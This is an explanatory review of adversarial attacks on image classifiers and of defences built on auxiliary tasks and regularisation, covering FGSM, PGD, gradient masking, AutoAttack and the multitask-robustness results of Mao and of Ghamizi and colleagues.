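# Auxiliary tasks and regularisation for the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

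## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is protection against it measured?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the image, chosen to make the classifier return the wrong label. The altered image, called an adversarial example, usually looks the same as the original to a person. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2013. Two families of defence act during training, one by giving the network extra tasks to learn alongside classification and the other by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises.

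Such defences are easier to propose than to verify. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade in which researchers published defences and others broke them with better attacks. How far a measurement of protection can be trusted therefore depends on the strength of the attack used in the test.

### The attacker's problem

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Given an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, within a size limit, that makes the network give x + δ a label other than y.

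The limit consists of a norm, which measures the perturbation's size, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may alter all 3,072 numbers, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps of an 8-bit image, or about 3% of the range. That is the usual CIFAR-10 setting on RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy models lose when made robust, drew 98 models from the leaderboard at that setting and only 20 at its ℓ2 setting, where the budget is 0.5. A perturbation that changes every number by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, so a robustness score means little without its norm and ε.

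A perturbation's norm is only a rough measure of how noticeable it is to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, focus on ℓ∞-bounded attacks and run some further tests under ℓ2, but they call better measures of perceptual similarity an important direction for research.

A full threat model also states what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's architecture, weights and defence. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only query the network, or must build adversarial examples on a different network, which often fool the target too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues that a convincing threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. It also argues against limiting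 the attacker's computing time, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the network more robust.

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the term "robust accuracy" to Mądry and colleagues, who measured it with one particular attack, and warns that the score is sensitive to how the tester configures that attack.

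### FGSM and PGD

Training relies on a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. For classifiers, the loss is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attacker can keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to raise it. The input gradient ∇ₓL, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value, gives the direction to change each pixel.

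The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, does this in one step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method and found that it caused nearly every model tested to misclassify images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.1 gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87%. Both budgets are several times larger than 8/255, but the second is not directly comparable because the CIFAR-10 pixels had been rescaled.

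Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. It begins at a random point within the budget and repeats

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x′, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π clips the result back to within ε of the original image. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, it can follow a loss surface that curves. For other norms the recipe is the same with a different step direction; under ℓ2, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs.

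Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD gets stuck at poor solutions by restarting it from 100,000 random points for single images. The runs ended at many different points, but the loss there was almost always about the same. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture was reasonable for the networks they tested, but it fails for networks whose gradients are uninformative, and these networks caused much of the later difficulty in measuring robustness.

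### Why small changes add up

A short calculation shows how much damage a budget can do. Let g stand for the input gradient. For a small perturbation the loss changes by approximately the sum of each gradient entry times the change in that pixel value, written g · δ. If no change exceeds ε, the sum cannot exceed ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. That second sum is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, so

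rise in loss ≲ ε · ‖g‖₁

The attacker reaches this limit by setting every change to ε with the sign of the matching gradient entry, which is the FGSM step. The same argument works for other norms. An attacker bounded in the ℓp norm can raise the loss by about ε times the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) set out and tested this estimate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*.

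A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If every gradient entry has size 0.01, no single pixel has much effect, but with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 the loss can rise by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, this rise multiplies that probability by about 0.38. A probability of 90% drops to 34%, and another class may now come first. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the effects cancel and the typical change in the loss is about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. This is why a network can classify images correctly despite camera noise and still fail under attack.

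Ordinary training rewards correct labels on the training images but does not constrain the gradient around them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that continuing to train after the training loss had stopped falling could slightly improve test accuracy, but made the gradients much larger and the network more fragile. They also proved that in common architectures with freshly initialised weights, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Going from 32 to 256 pixels a side multiplies the inputs by 64, so the predicted rise in loss becomes eight times as large. In their experiments on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, this growth persisted after training and faded only under strong regularisation.

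Goodfellow and colleagues report that generic remedies such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training), pretraining and averaging several models gave no significant protection. Training with random noise did not give significant protection either. One of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, while similar networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

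Goodfellow and colleagues thought neural networks were vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether this is literally true. A network built from standard components is made up of many linear pieces, and the paper found that real images lie on different pieces from their FGSM counterparts, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The strict linear account is therefore wrong, although large gradients may still cause much of the harm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average gradient norm predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever training method they used. But their attacks in that experiment changed pixels by at most 0.5% of the range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. At the full 8/255, a linear estimate of vulnerability is a useful guide to what matters but should not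 be read as a bound.

### Adversarial training

If ordinary training ignores the neighbourhood of each image, one answer is to train on the worst point in that neighbourhood. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the attacker's search for the perturbation that most increases the loss, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, one runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With seven PGD steps per batch, as in their CIFAR-10 runs, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

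Adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at 8/255, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD. They found one step adequate for smaller budgets, where the loss is closer to linear, which fits the results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

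Their larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, the adversarially trained version had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. The same network's measured robust accuracy therefore varied by more than ten points depending only on the attack. Larger models and extra data have since raised such scores, but adversarial training is still the baseline that other methods have to beat. However, it lowers clean accuracy, and protection against one kind of perturbation carries over only partly to others.

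### Gradient masking

PGD needs a useful gradient. Some defences spoil the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. The attack then fails and the defence looks strong. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can cause this. A step that has no derivative, such as rounding pixel values, shatters the gradient. Randomness at test time makes each gradient a noisy sample. A very long chain of computation makes the gradient vanish or explode.

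The attacker can overcome each of these problems by replacing the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, averaging the gradient over many random draws, or rewriting the problem to remove the long chain. Athalye and colleagues used these techniques on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one in part. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on masking, and the attacks did not refute its claims.

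Something is wrong with an evaluation if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or if random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Robust accuracy should also fall to zero when the perturbation budget becomes very large. An attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart.

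Masking also arises by accident, which matters for any method that adds a penalty to training. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) tested networks with no special defence, including one trained with very heavy weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Under five PGD steps on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, this network kept 7.11% accuracy, against 0.12% for a network without the penalty. That difference could have been mistaken for a benefit. After 100 steps the network's accuracy was below 0.1%, so the penalty had made adversarial examples slower to find but had removed hardly any of them.

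### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Results like these created demand for a test that did not depend on how well the tester chose step sizes. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced such a test, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

The first two attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far. One raises the cross-entropy. The other uses a loss based on a ratio of differences between class scores, because the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero when a network is extremely confident. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant causes this without changing any decisions, but it leaves the ratio the same. The third attack, FAB,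 looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients, so gradient masking does not interfere with it in the same way.

One CIFAR-10 model in the evaluation kept 79.7% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 40.2% under the full set of attacks, which shows the value of the mixture. For all but one of 49 deterministic models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of a model from Mądry and colleagues fell by only three points, to 44.0%.

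AutoAttack is still the standard in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026). *Adversarial Frontiers* also argues that testing at one fixed ε is brittle, because a failed attack can be mistaken for real robustness, and favours measuring over a range of budgets. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, proposed it as a minimum test rather than the ultimate attack.

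AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so a defence can happen to defeat them. To build an adaptive attack, somebody studies a particular defence and designs the attack against it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all had already undergone an adaptive evaluation by their own authors, but all thirteen still lost much of their claimed accuracy. Often those authors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was perhaps too strong. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool that assembles attacks from known components, and it clearly beat AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences. Still, such a tool can only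 recombine techniques that people have already found.

Even a good adaptive attack can miss adversarial examples, so empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share of images proven to be classified correctly under every perturbation within the budget, is a lower bound.

### A defence that collapsed

A recent case shows how convincing false robustness can look. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a classifier that needs no adversarial training. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the scores and then, for each class, takes one of the higher values across layers, but not the highest. The defence did well under AutoAttack. Its gradients also looked meaningful,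 since an attack aimed at "cat" produced something cat-like. Many researchers took that as a sign of real robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked it at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, caused by the random noise and CrossMax. They therefore averaged gradients over the randomness, crafted adversarial examples on a copy of the defence that replaced CrossMax with a plain average, and transferred them to the real defence.

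| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD, transferred from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

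The figures come from 100 test images, which leaves an uncertainty of a few points, too small to explain a fall of fifty. None of the techniques was new. The first version of the attack report had a bug that allowed perturbations up to ten times the permitted size. Fort found it, and the table gives the corrected results. Attacks therefore need checking too, and Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the adversarial images to disk and having a separate program verify the size of the perturbations and score the images.

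### Auxiliary tasks and regularisers

An auxiliary task is an extra task that a network learns alongside its main task, the one whose accuracy matters. The two tasks share most of the network's layers but have separate outputs, and training minimises a weighted sum of their losses, L_main + λ · L_aux. People may supply the extra labels, such as an outline of each object, or the labels may come from the image itself, which makes the task self-supervised. For example, a picture can be rotated by a quarter turn and the network trained to predict the rotation. A regulariser, which needs no second task, either adds a quantity computed from the network to the loss, L_main + λ · R, or constrains the weights directly, so that training favours some networks over others that fit the data equally well. Examples are weight decay and, as the first-order estimate suggests, a penalty on the size of the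 input gradient. Both approaches may be combined with adversarial training or replace it, and a gain in one setting need not carry over to the other.

### Invariance, equivariance and spatial attacks

The definitions so far do not depend on the spatial structure of images. Reordering the 3,072 numbers in the same way for every image leaves the norms unchanged. But spatial structure matters when an image is moved or mirrored, and a network's response to such a change can follow one of two patterns.

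If a photograph of a cat on the left side of a sofa is flipped from left to right, its class label is still "cat". This is invariance, where the output is the same after the transformation, f(t(x)) = f(x). A segmentation map assigns a class to every pixel, so the cat-shaped region has to flip along with the photograph. This is equivariance, f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)), where t′ is the corresponding change to the output, as *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) sets out with rotated images. Invariance is the special case in which t′ does nothing, although *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) notes that authors often contrast the two to stress that an equivariant output keeps the information about how the image moved.

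A classifier's inner features can be equivariant, meaning that they move with the image, while its final label stays fixed. Training can encourage equivariance directly. *PiCIE* (2021), a method for segmenting images without human labels, computes one set of features from a transformed image and another by transforming the features of the original, then trains the network to group the two sets in the same way. Exact equivariance is often unattainable because rotating an image by an arbitrary angle cuts off its corners.

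A spatial attack rotates or shifts the picture instead of changing pixel values freely, and searches for an angle or offset at which the predicted label changes. Norm budgets do not describe such an attack well. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel changes the values along it from 0 to 1. This is an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255, though a person would hardly see it. High robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore does not establish robustness to small shifts and rotations, and researchers test for those separately.

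## Does training on several tasks make a network harder to attack?

The simplest auxiliary-task defence trains the network to predict more without changing the training images. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued that this makes a network more robust, and that deep networks are vulnerable partly because they learn too few tasks. They supported the claim with a theorem and with experiments on street scenes and indoor photographs.

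In their networks, a backbone of shared layers feeds a separate decoder for each task. Most of the tasks are dense prediction rather than image classification, so the network outputs a value for every pixel, such as the kind of object it belongs to or its distance from the camera. (Such outputs should be equivariant, but nothing in the training enforces this.) An attacker can use either a single-task attack, which raises the loss of one task, or a multitask attack, which raises the combined loss of several.

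### Why a joint attack gets harder

The theorem starts from the first-order estimate of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, in which the rise in loss is about ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. Mao and colleagues apply it to the average loss of M tasks. Write rᵢ for the input gradient of task i. The gradient of the average loss is then

R = (1/M) · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M)

and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can raise the average loss by about ε · ‖R‖₂. How long R is depends on whether the task gradients point the same way or partly cancel.

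Suppose that each task gradient averages to zero over the images and has mean squared length σ², and that any two of them have correlation ρ, so that rᵢ · rⱼ averages ρσ². Expanding the square of R gives M terms of size σ² and M(M − 1) cross terms of size ρσ²:

average of ‖R‖² = (1/M²) · [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] = σ² · (1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M

The typical length of the joint gradient is the square root of this:

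σ · √((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M)

For four uncorrelated tasks the factor is 0.50, so the attacker can raise the average loss by only half as much as for one task. For four tasks with ρ = 0.5, it is 0.79. If ρ = 1, the tasks are effectively the same and adding more doesn't help. As the number of tasks grows, the factor falls towards √ρ, which is 0.71 for ρ = 0.5, so most of the benefit of correlated tasks comes from the first few. The factor shrinks to zero, as 1/√M, only when the tasks are uncorrelated. The published theorem is slightly more general because it lets each pair of tasks have its own covariance.

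Semantic segmentation can count as many tasks, one for each pixel the network labels. Mao and colleagues used this to test the prediction on a network trained to segment street scenes. They attacked random subsets of its output pixels and averaged the results over 20 draws. With larger subsets, the joint gradient was shorter and the network kept more of its accuracy under FGSM and PGD. The gains slowed as the subset grew, which fits the formula, because a larger subset contains more neighbouring pixels with correlated gradients.

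They also added whole tasks one at a time to a network for indoor scenes. The joint gradient again became shorter, except when they added depth estimation. They attribute this exception to the large range of depth values, which leads to large losses and gradients. The theorem assumes that all task gradients have the same typical size, and depth does not meet that assumption.

### What the theorem leaves open

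The theorem limits how far an attacker can raise the average loss, but not how far they can raise the loss on any one task. Suppose four tasks have gradients of length 1 at right angles to each other. An attack on the average loss has to split its budget ε across all four gradients, and raises each task's loss by about ε/2. An attacker who targets only one task can follow that task's gradient and raise its loss by ε, the same as if the other three tasks were absent. Extra tasks can help against this attacker only if training on them makes the main task's own gradient smaller, which the theorem does not address.

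The theorem also weights all tasks equally, whereas in the single-task experiments Mao and colleagues gave the main task a weight of 1 and the auxiliary tasks weights between 0.001 and 0.1. With these weights, the joint gradient is almost the same as the main task's gradient, so there is very little cancellation.

The proof also treats the choice of attack norm as unimportant and uses ℓ2, while all the experiments use ℓ∞. If one task's gradient is confined to the left half of the image and another's to the right half, an ℓ2 attacker has to divide a fixed total length between the halves. An ℓ∞ attacker has a separate limit for each pixel, so it can perturb both halves fully and hurt each task as much as a dedicated attack would. If the two gradients overlap everywhere with unrelated signs, there is cancellation under ℓ∞ too. The benefit therefore depends on where in the image the gradients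 fall, which correlation alone does not capture.

Mao and colleagues justify the zero-mean assumption by saying that the model has converged. But convergence brings the average gradient close to zero only with respect to the weights, not the pixels, so the zero mean is an extra assumption.

### The experiments

Mao and colleagues trained networks on Cityscapes, a collection of photographs of urban streets, for segmentation, depth estimation and image reconstruction, in which the network reproduces its input. They measured segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and then averaged. A perfect score is 100.

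The table gives results under single-task attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 setting. MIM is an iterative attack with momentum, and Houdini is built to lower the mIoU score directly.

| Attack | Segmentation alone (mIoU, higher is better) | Segmentation with reconstruction | Depth alone (error, lower is better) | Depth with segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.58 | 49.61 | 1.799 | 1.792 |
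| FGSM | 26.35 | 26.79 | 3.16 | 3.01 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 13.04 | 14.76 | 6.96 | 6.15 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.15 | 11.22 | 10.8 | 9.69 |
| MIM, 100 steps | 9.90 | 10.93 | 12.04 | 10.72 |
| Houdini, 100 steps | 5.04 | 6.24 | – | – |

The auxiliary task helped slightly under every attack. PGD with 100 steps lowered the single-task network's segmentation score by 38 points, and learning to reconstruct images as well reduced that loss by about one point. It also reduced the depth error under attack from six times its clean value to a little over five times. The gain for segmentation was no larger under multitask attacks, the case the theorem covers. On a bigger network, two auxiliary tasks raised the segmentation score under attack from 15.75 to 16.36 and cut the depth error from 6.81 to 5.81.

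Broader evidence comes from Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. Mao and colleagues used eleven of these tasks, including segmentation, two versions of depth, surface normals (the direction each surface faces), edges, keypoints and curvature. They paired each main task with each of the other ten, trained a model on each of the 110 pairs, and attacked the main task with 50 steps of PGD at 4/255. They report that 90 of the 110 models did better under attack than the corresponding single-task model, with an average relative improvement of 10.23%. Their table shows 88 clear improvements and one tie, but the difference is too small to matter. On clean images, 70 of the 110 models improved.

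A few large gains pull the average up, and the median gain in the table is about 7.6%. Training with segmentation cut the error under attack for one version of depth estimation by 59%, while surface normals improved by 3.9% on average and image reconstruction got slightly worse. Adding reshading, which predicts how the scene would look under a particular light, made the other version of depth estimation 17% worse. The best partner for segmentation was depth estimation, which raised its score under attack from 13.36 to 19.32. That is still less than half of the 43.19 that the single-task network scored on clean images.

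Mao and colleagues also chose the weights in a way that favours the auxiliary tasks. For each pair they tried weights of 0.1 and 0.01 and kept whichever performed better under attack. Because training runs differ by chance, taking the better of two gives a small average gain even if the auxiliary task does nothing. This can hardly explain improvements of 40% or 50%, but it could explain some of the small ones.

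### Combining extra tasks with adversarial training

Mao and colleagues also tested whether auxiliary tasks add anything to adversarial training, again on Cityscapes at 4/255. Adversarial training alone raised the segmentation score under the Houdini attack from 5.04 to 17.05 but lowered the clean score from 48.58 to 41.95. Adding depth estimation raised both scores, to 19.45 under attack and 43.27 on clean images. When depth estimation was the main task, the best combination cut the error under attack by 8.4%, from 2.85 to 2.61.

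These gains are useful, especially as clean performance also improved. But adversarial training alone gained 12 points under Houdini, ten times the 1.2 points that an auxiliary task alone gained. The comparison between multitask and single-task adversarial training is also not quite fair. For each batch of images, the multitask procedure makes one set of adversarial examples against the main task and another against all tasks together, and updates the network on both, whereas the single-task procedure makes one set and one update. Both ran for 200 epochs (passes through the data), so the multitask network had roughly twice as many adversarial updates, which may explain some of the improvement.

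### A wider test

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) repeated the Taskonomy experiments under more conditions. They considered 935 combinations of the same eleven tasks, weighted equally, and varied the attack's norm and budget as well as the network. They left out Cityscapes because, according to their 2021 preprint of the work, such datasets have less variety and models trained on them are weak even against single-task attacks.

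They confirmed the original claim under ℓ2 attacks. Adding tasks did not reliably help under ℓ∞ attacks, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them. It also did not reliably help at budgets above 4/255, the level Mao and colleagues used in their single-task tests. Larger networks did worse. With ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 backbones, 80% of the multitask models were more vulnerable to a single-task attack than their single-task counterparts.

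The contrast between the norms is hard to interpret because Ghamizi and colleagues set the budget to 8/255 for both. In a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the size Mao and colleagues used for these pairs, an ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 13.9, which is 443 times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 attack was therefore far weaker, and the first-order estimate behind the theorem is most accurate for very small perturbations. The ℓ2 results may agree with the theorem as much because of the small budget as because of the norm.

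Ghamizi and colleagues also measured robustness differently. They used relative task vulnerability, which is the increase in error under attack divided by the clean error, so a value of 5 means that the attack added five times the clean error. Mao and colleagues compared the errors under attack directly. The two measures can disagree. If an auxiliary task lowers the clean error from 1.0 to 0.8 and the error under attack from 5.0 to 4.5, the network is more robust by the direct comparison, but its relative vulnerability rises from 4.0 to 4.6.

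Their conclusion that single-task models were never more vulnerable than multitask ones under ℓ∞ attacks is stronger than their results support. When they paired five tasks with each other and used single-task PGD at 8/255, the auxiliary task lowered vulnerability in 11 of 20 pairs. It helped in all four pairs with surface normals as the main task and in none of those with segmentation as the main task. Against Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD used in AutoAttack, it helped in 9 of 20. An auxiliary task picked without further knowledge is therefore about as likely to hurt as to help.

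### Marginal vulnerability

To explain this, Ghamizi and colleagues look at what each task contributes. They define the marginal vulnerability of a task as the change in the vulnerability of the joint loss when that task joins the set under attack. If N tasks are already under attack and all tasks have equal weight, they show that to first order the change is at most

ε · ( E‖r_new‖ + max over i ≤ N of E‖rᵢ‖ )

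where E stands for the average over images and r_new is the gradient of the added task. The number of tasks does not appear. What counts is how vulnerable the new task is and how vulnerable the weakest of the existing tasks is.

This is only an upper limit, and it is a loose one. The new joint gradient is (N · R + r_new)/(N + 1), where R is the old one, and by the triangle inequality its length is at most (N‖R‖ + ‖r_new‖)/(N + 1). Subtracting ‖R‖ gives a tighter limit on the change:

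ε · ( E‖r_new‖ − E‖R‖ ) / (N + 1)

A new task can therefore make the joint loss more vulnerable only if its gradient is longer on average than the current joint gradient, and its influence shrinks as the number of tasks grows. This agrees with Ghamizi and colleagues that adding a vulnerable task can do harm. It also means that the number of tasks still matters, which their bound does not show.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on five tasks and then attacked one task, two tasks, and so on up to five. The vulnerability of the joint loss often rose as they added tasks to the attack, and most of the increase came when they added segmentation. Part of that increase may be due to a difference in units, because the segmentation loss is a cross-entropy and the others are absolute errors, so equal rises in the two kinds of loss are not equivalent.

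Marginal vulnerability is also a poor guide to which task will protect another. Segmentation did the most damage to the joint loss, but was often the most helpful auxiliary task. It reduced the relative vulnerability of surface normals from 10.82 to 7.43 under PGD and from 19.02 to 12.99 under Auto-PGD, more than any other auxiliary task did. The bound covers only the effect of attacking a task, not the effect of training on it.

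### Why reweighting the tasks seemed to work

Ghamizi and colleagues next changed the task weights to those that Taskonomy's creators had published for combinations of its tasks. These weights were chosen to keep any one task from dominating training. With them, vulnerability to single-task PGD fell in all 20 pairs, in some by more than two thirds.

They suspected gradient masking and tried two stronger attacks, Auto-PGD and their own weighted gradient descent. Weighted gradient descent tracks how far each task's loss has moved from its starting value, compares this with the average over tasks, and rescales the task gradients at every step. The aim is to affect tasks that make up only a small part of the joint loss. The table shows relative task vulnerability (lower is better) for some of the pairs.

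| Main task, with auxiliary task | PGD, equal weights | PGD, reweighted | Auto-PGD, equal weights | Auto-PGD, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, with depth | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Depth, with segmentation | 5.74 | 1.25 | 17.17 | 18.27 |
| Surface normals, with segmentation | 7.43 | 6.61 | 12.99 | 12.35 |
| Object edges, with depth | 19.29 | 5.50 | 171.8 | 78.65 |
| Object edges, with Euclidean depth | 18.44 | 8.02 | 159.7 | 377.8 |

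Reweighting reduced vulnerability to ordinary PGD in every pair, but to Auto-PGD in only 11 of the 20 pairs and to the weighted attack in six.

Ghamizi and colleagues attribute the original gain against attacks on several tasks at once to one task's gradient dominating the others. PGD on a joint loss follows the sign of the summed task gradients, so a task with a much larger gradient than the rest mostly determines that sign. The perturbation then harms the dominant task but has little effect on the others. An attack that rebalances the gradients removes this protection.

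However, dominance cannot explain the gain under single-task PGD. Multiplying one task's loss by a constant doesn't change the sign of its gradient, so the attack takes the same steps whatever the weight. The gain must come from how training with those weights changed the network. PGD's 25 fixed-size steps probably made poor progress on the resulting loss surface, while Auto-PGD could still find the adversarial examples. Lee and Chandrakasan's network with heavy weight decay behaved similarly.

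### What careful selection recovers

Having ruled out weights, Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the one workable approach is to choose auxiliary tasks carefully. They write that for every main task at least one partner made the network less vulnerable even to the stronger attacks. With equal weights under Auto-PGD, this is true of four of their five tasks:

| Main task | Vulnerability alone | With the best auxiliary task | Best auxiliary task |
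|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.89 | 0.88 | Surface normals |
| Depth | 23.88 | 13.50 | Euclidean depth |
| Euclidean depth | 20.15 | 15.08 | Depth |
| Surface normals | 19.02 | 12.99 | Segmentation |
| Object edges | 81.77 | 135.4 | Segmentation |

For segmentation the difference is negligible, and for object edges every partner task made the result worse. The reductions for the other three tasks, between 25% and 43%, are substantial in relative terms, but the attack still added at least 13 times the clean error in the depth networks and nearly as much in the surface-normal network. These reductions are also for the best of four partners, chosen afterwards using the same attack that measures the benefit. The two versions of depth were each other's best partners, although they are nearly the same task. This is the opposite of what the original theorem suggests, since it favours tasks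 with uncorrelated gradients.

Testing every combination takes a lot of compute, so Ghamizi and colleagues looked for faster ways to predict vulnerability. They correlated each combination's vulnerability with its vulnerability after a third of the training (0.55), with that of a smaller network trained on the same tasks (0.94), and with clean performance (0.98). These correlations probably overstate how well the methods work. The reported p-values fit a single pool of 25 combinations with different main tasks, and under PGD the main tasks differ in vulnerability by a factor of more than 20. A predictor could therefore score well by separating object edges from segmentation, even if it could not identify the best auxiliary task for either. The vulnerability measure also divides by clean error, so some correlation between the two is built in. To judge whether these methods help choose an auxiliary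 task, we need the correlation within each main task.

Later work has mostly used extra tasks alongside adversarial training instead of in its place, as in Guided Adversarial Training, which *GAT* (2023) introduced.

### Attacks that travel through shared layers

Mao and colleagues saw a practical advantage in having several tasks, because if an attacker fools one, the system can still rely on another. But the tasks share most of their layers, so a perturbation that distorts the shared features can affect every decoder that uses them.

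Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much an attack on one task damages the others. They used NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes labelled for segmentation, depth and surface normals, and trained networks that ranged from three separate models to one model in which the tasks shared all five blocks of the backbone. They then attacked one task and divided the average relative damage to the other two by the relative damage to the target. For attacks on segmentation, this ratio rose from 0.02 with separate models to 0.46 with full sharing. For attacks on depth it rose from 0.08 to 0.15, and for attacks on surface normals from 0.17 to 0.53.

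Fully shared networks were more vulnerable than separate models on one dataset and less vulnerable on another. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that divides each task's gradient by that task's loss before adding the gradients, so that no task dominates. In its PGD form at 8/255, the attack lowered average performance on NYUv2 by 73% for separate models and 89% for the fully shared one. On a five-task version of Taskonomy, the drops were 274% for separate models and 196% for the shared one. Drops can exceed 100% because errors can more than double. The fully shared networks had only a third or a fifth as many parameters as the separate ones, so these comparisons mix the effects of sharing and size.

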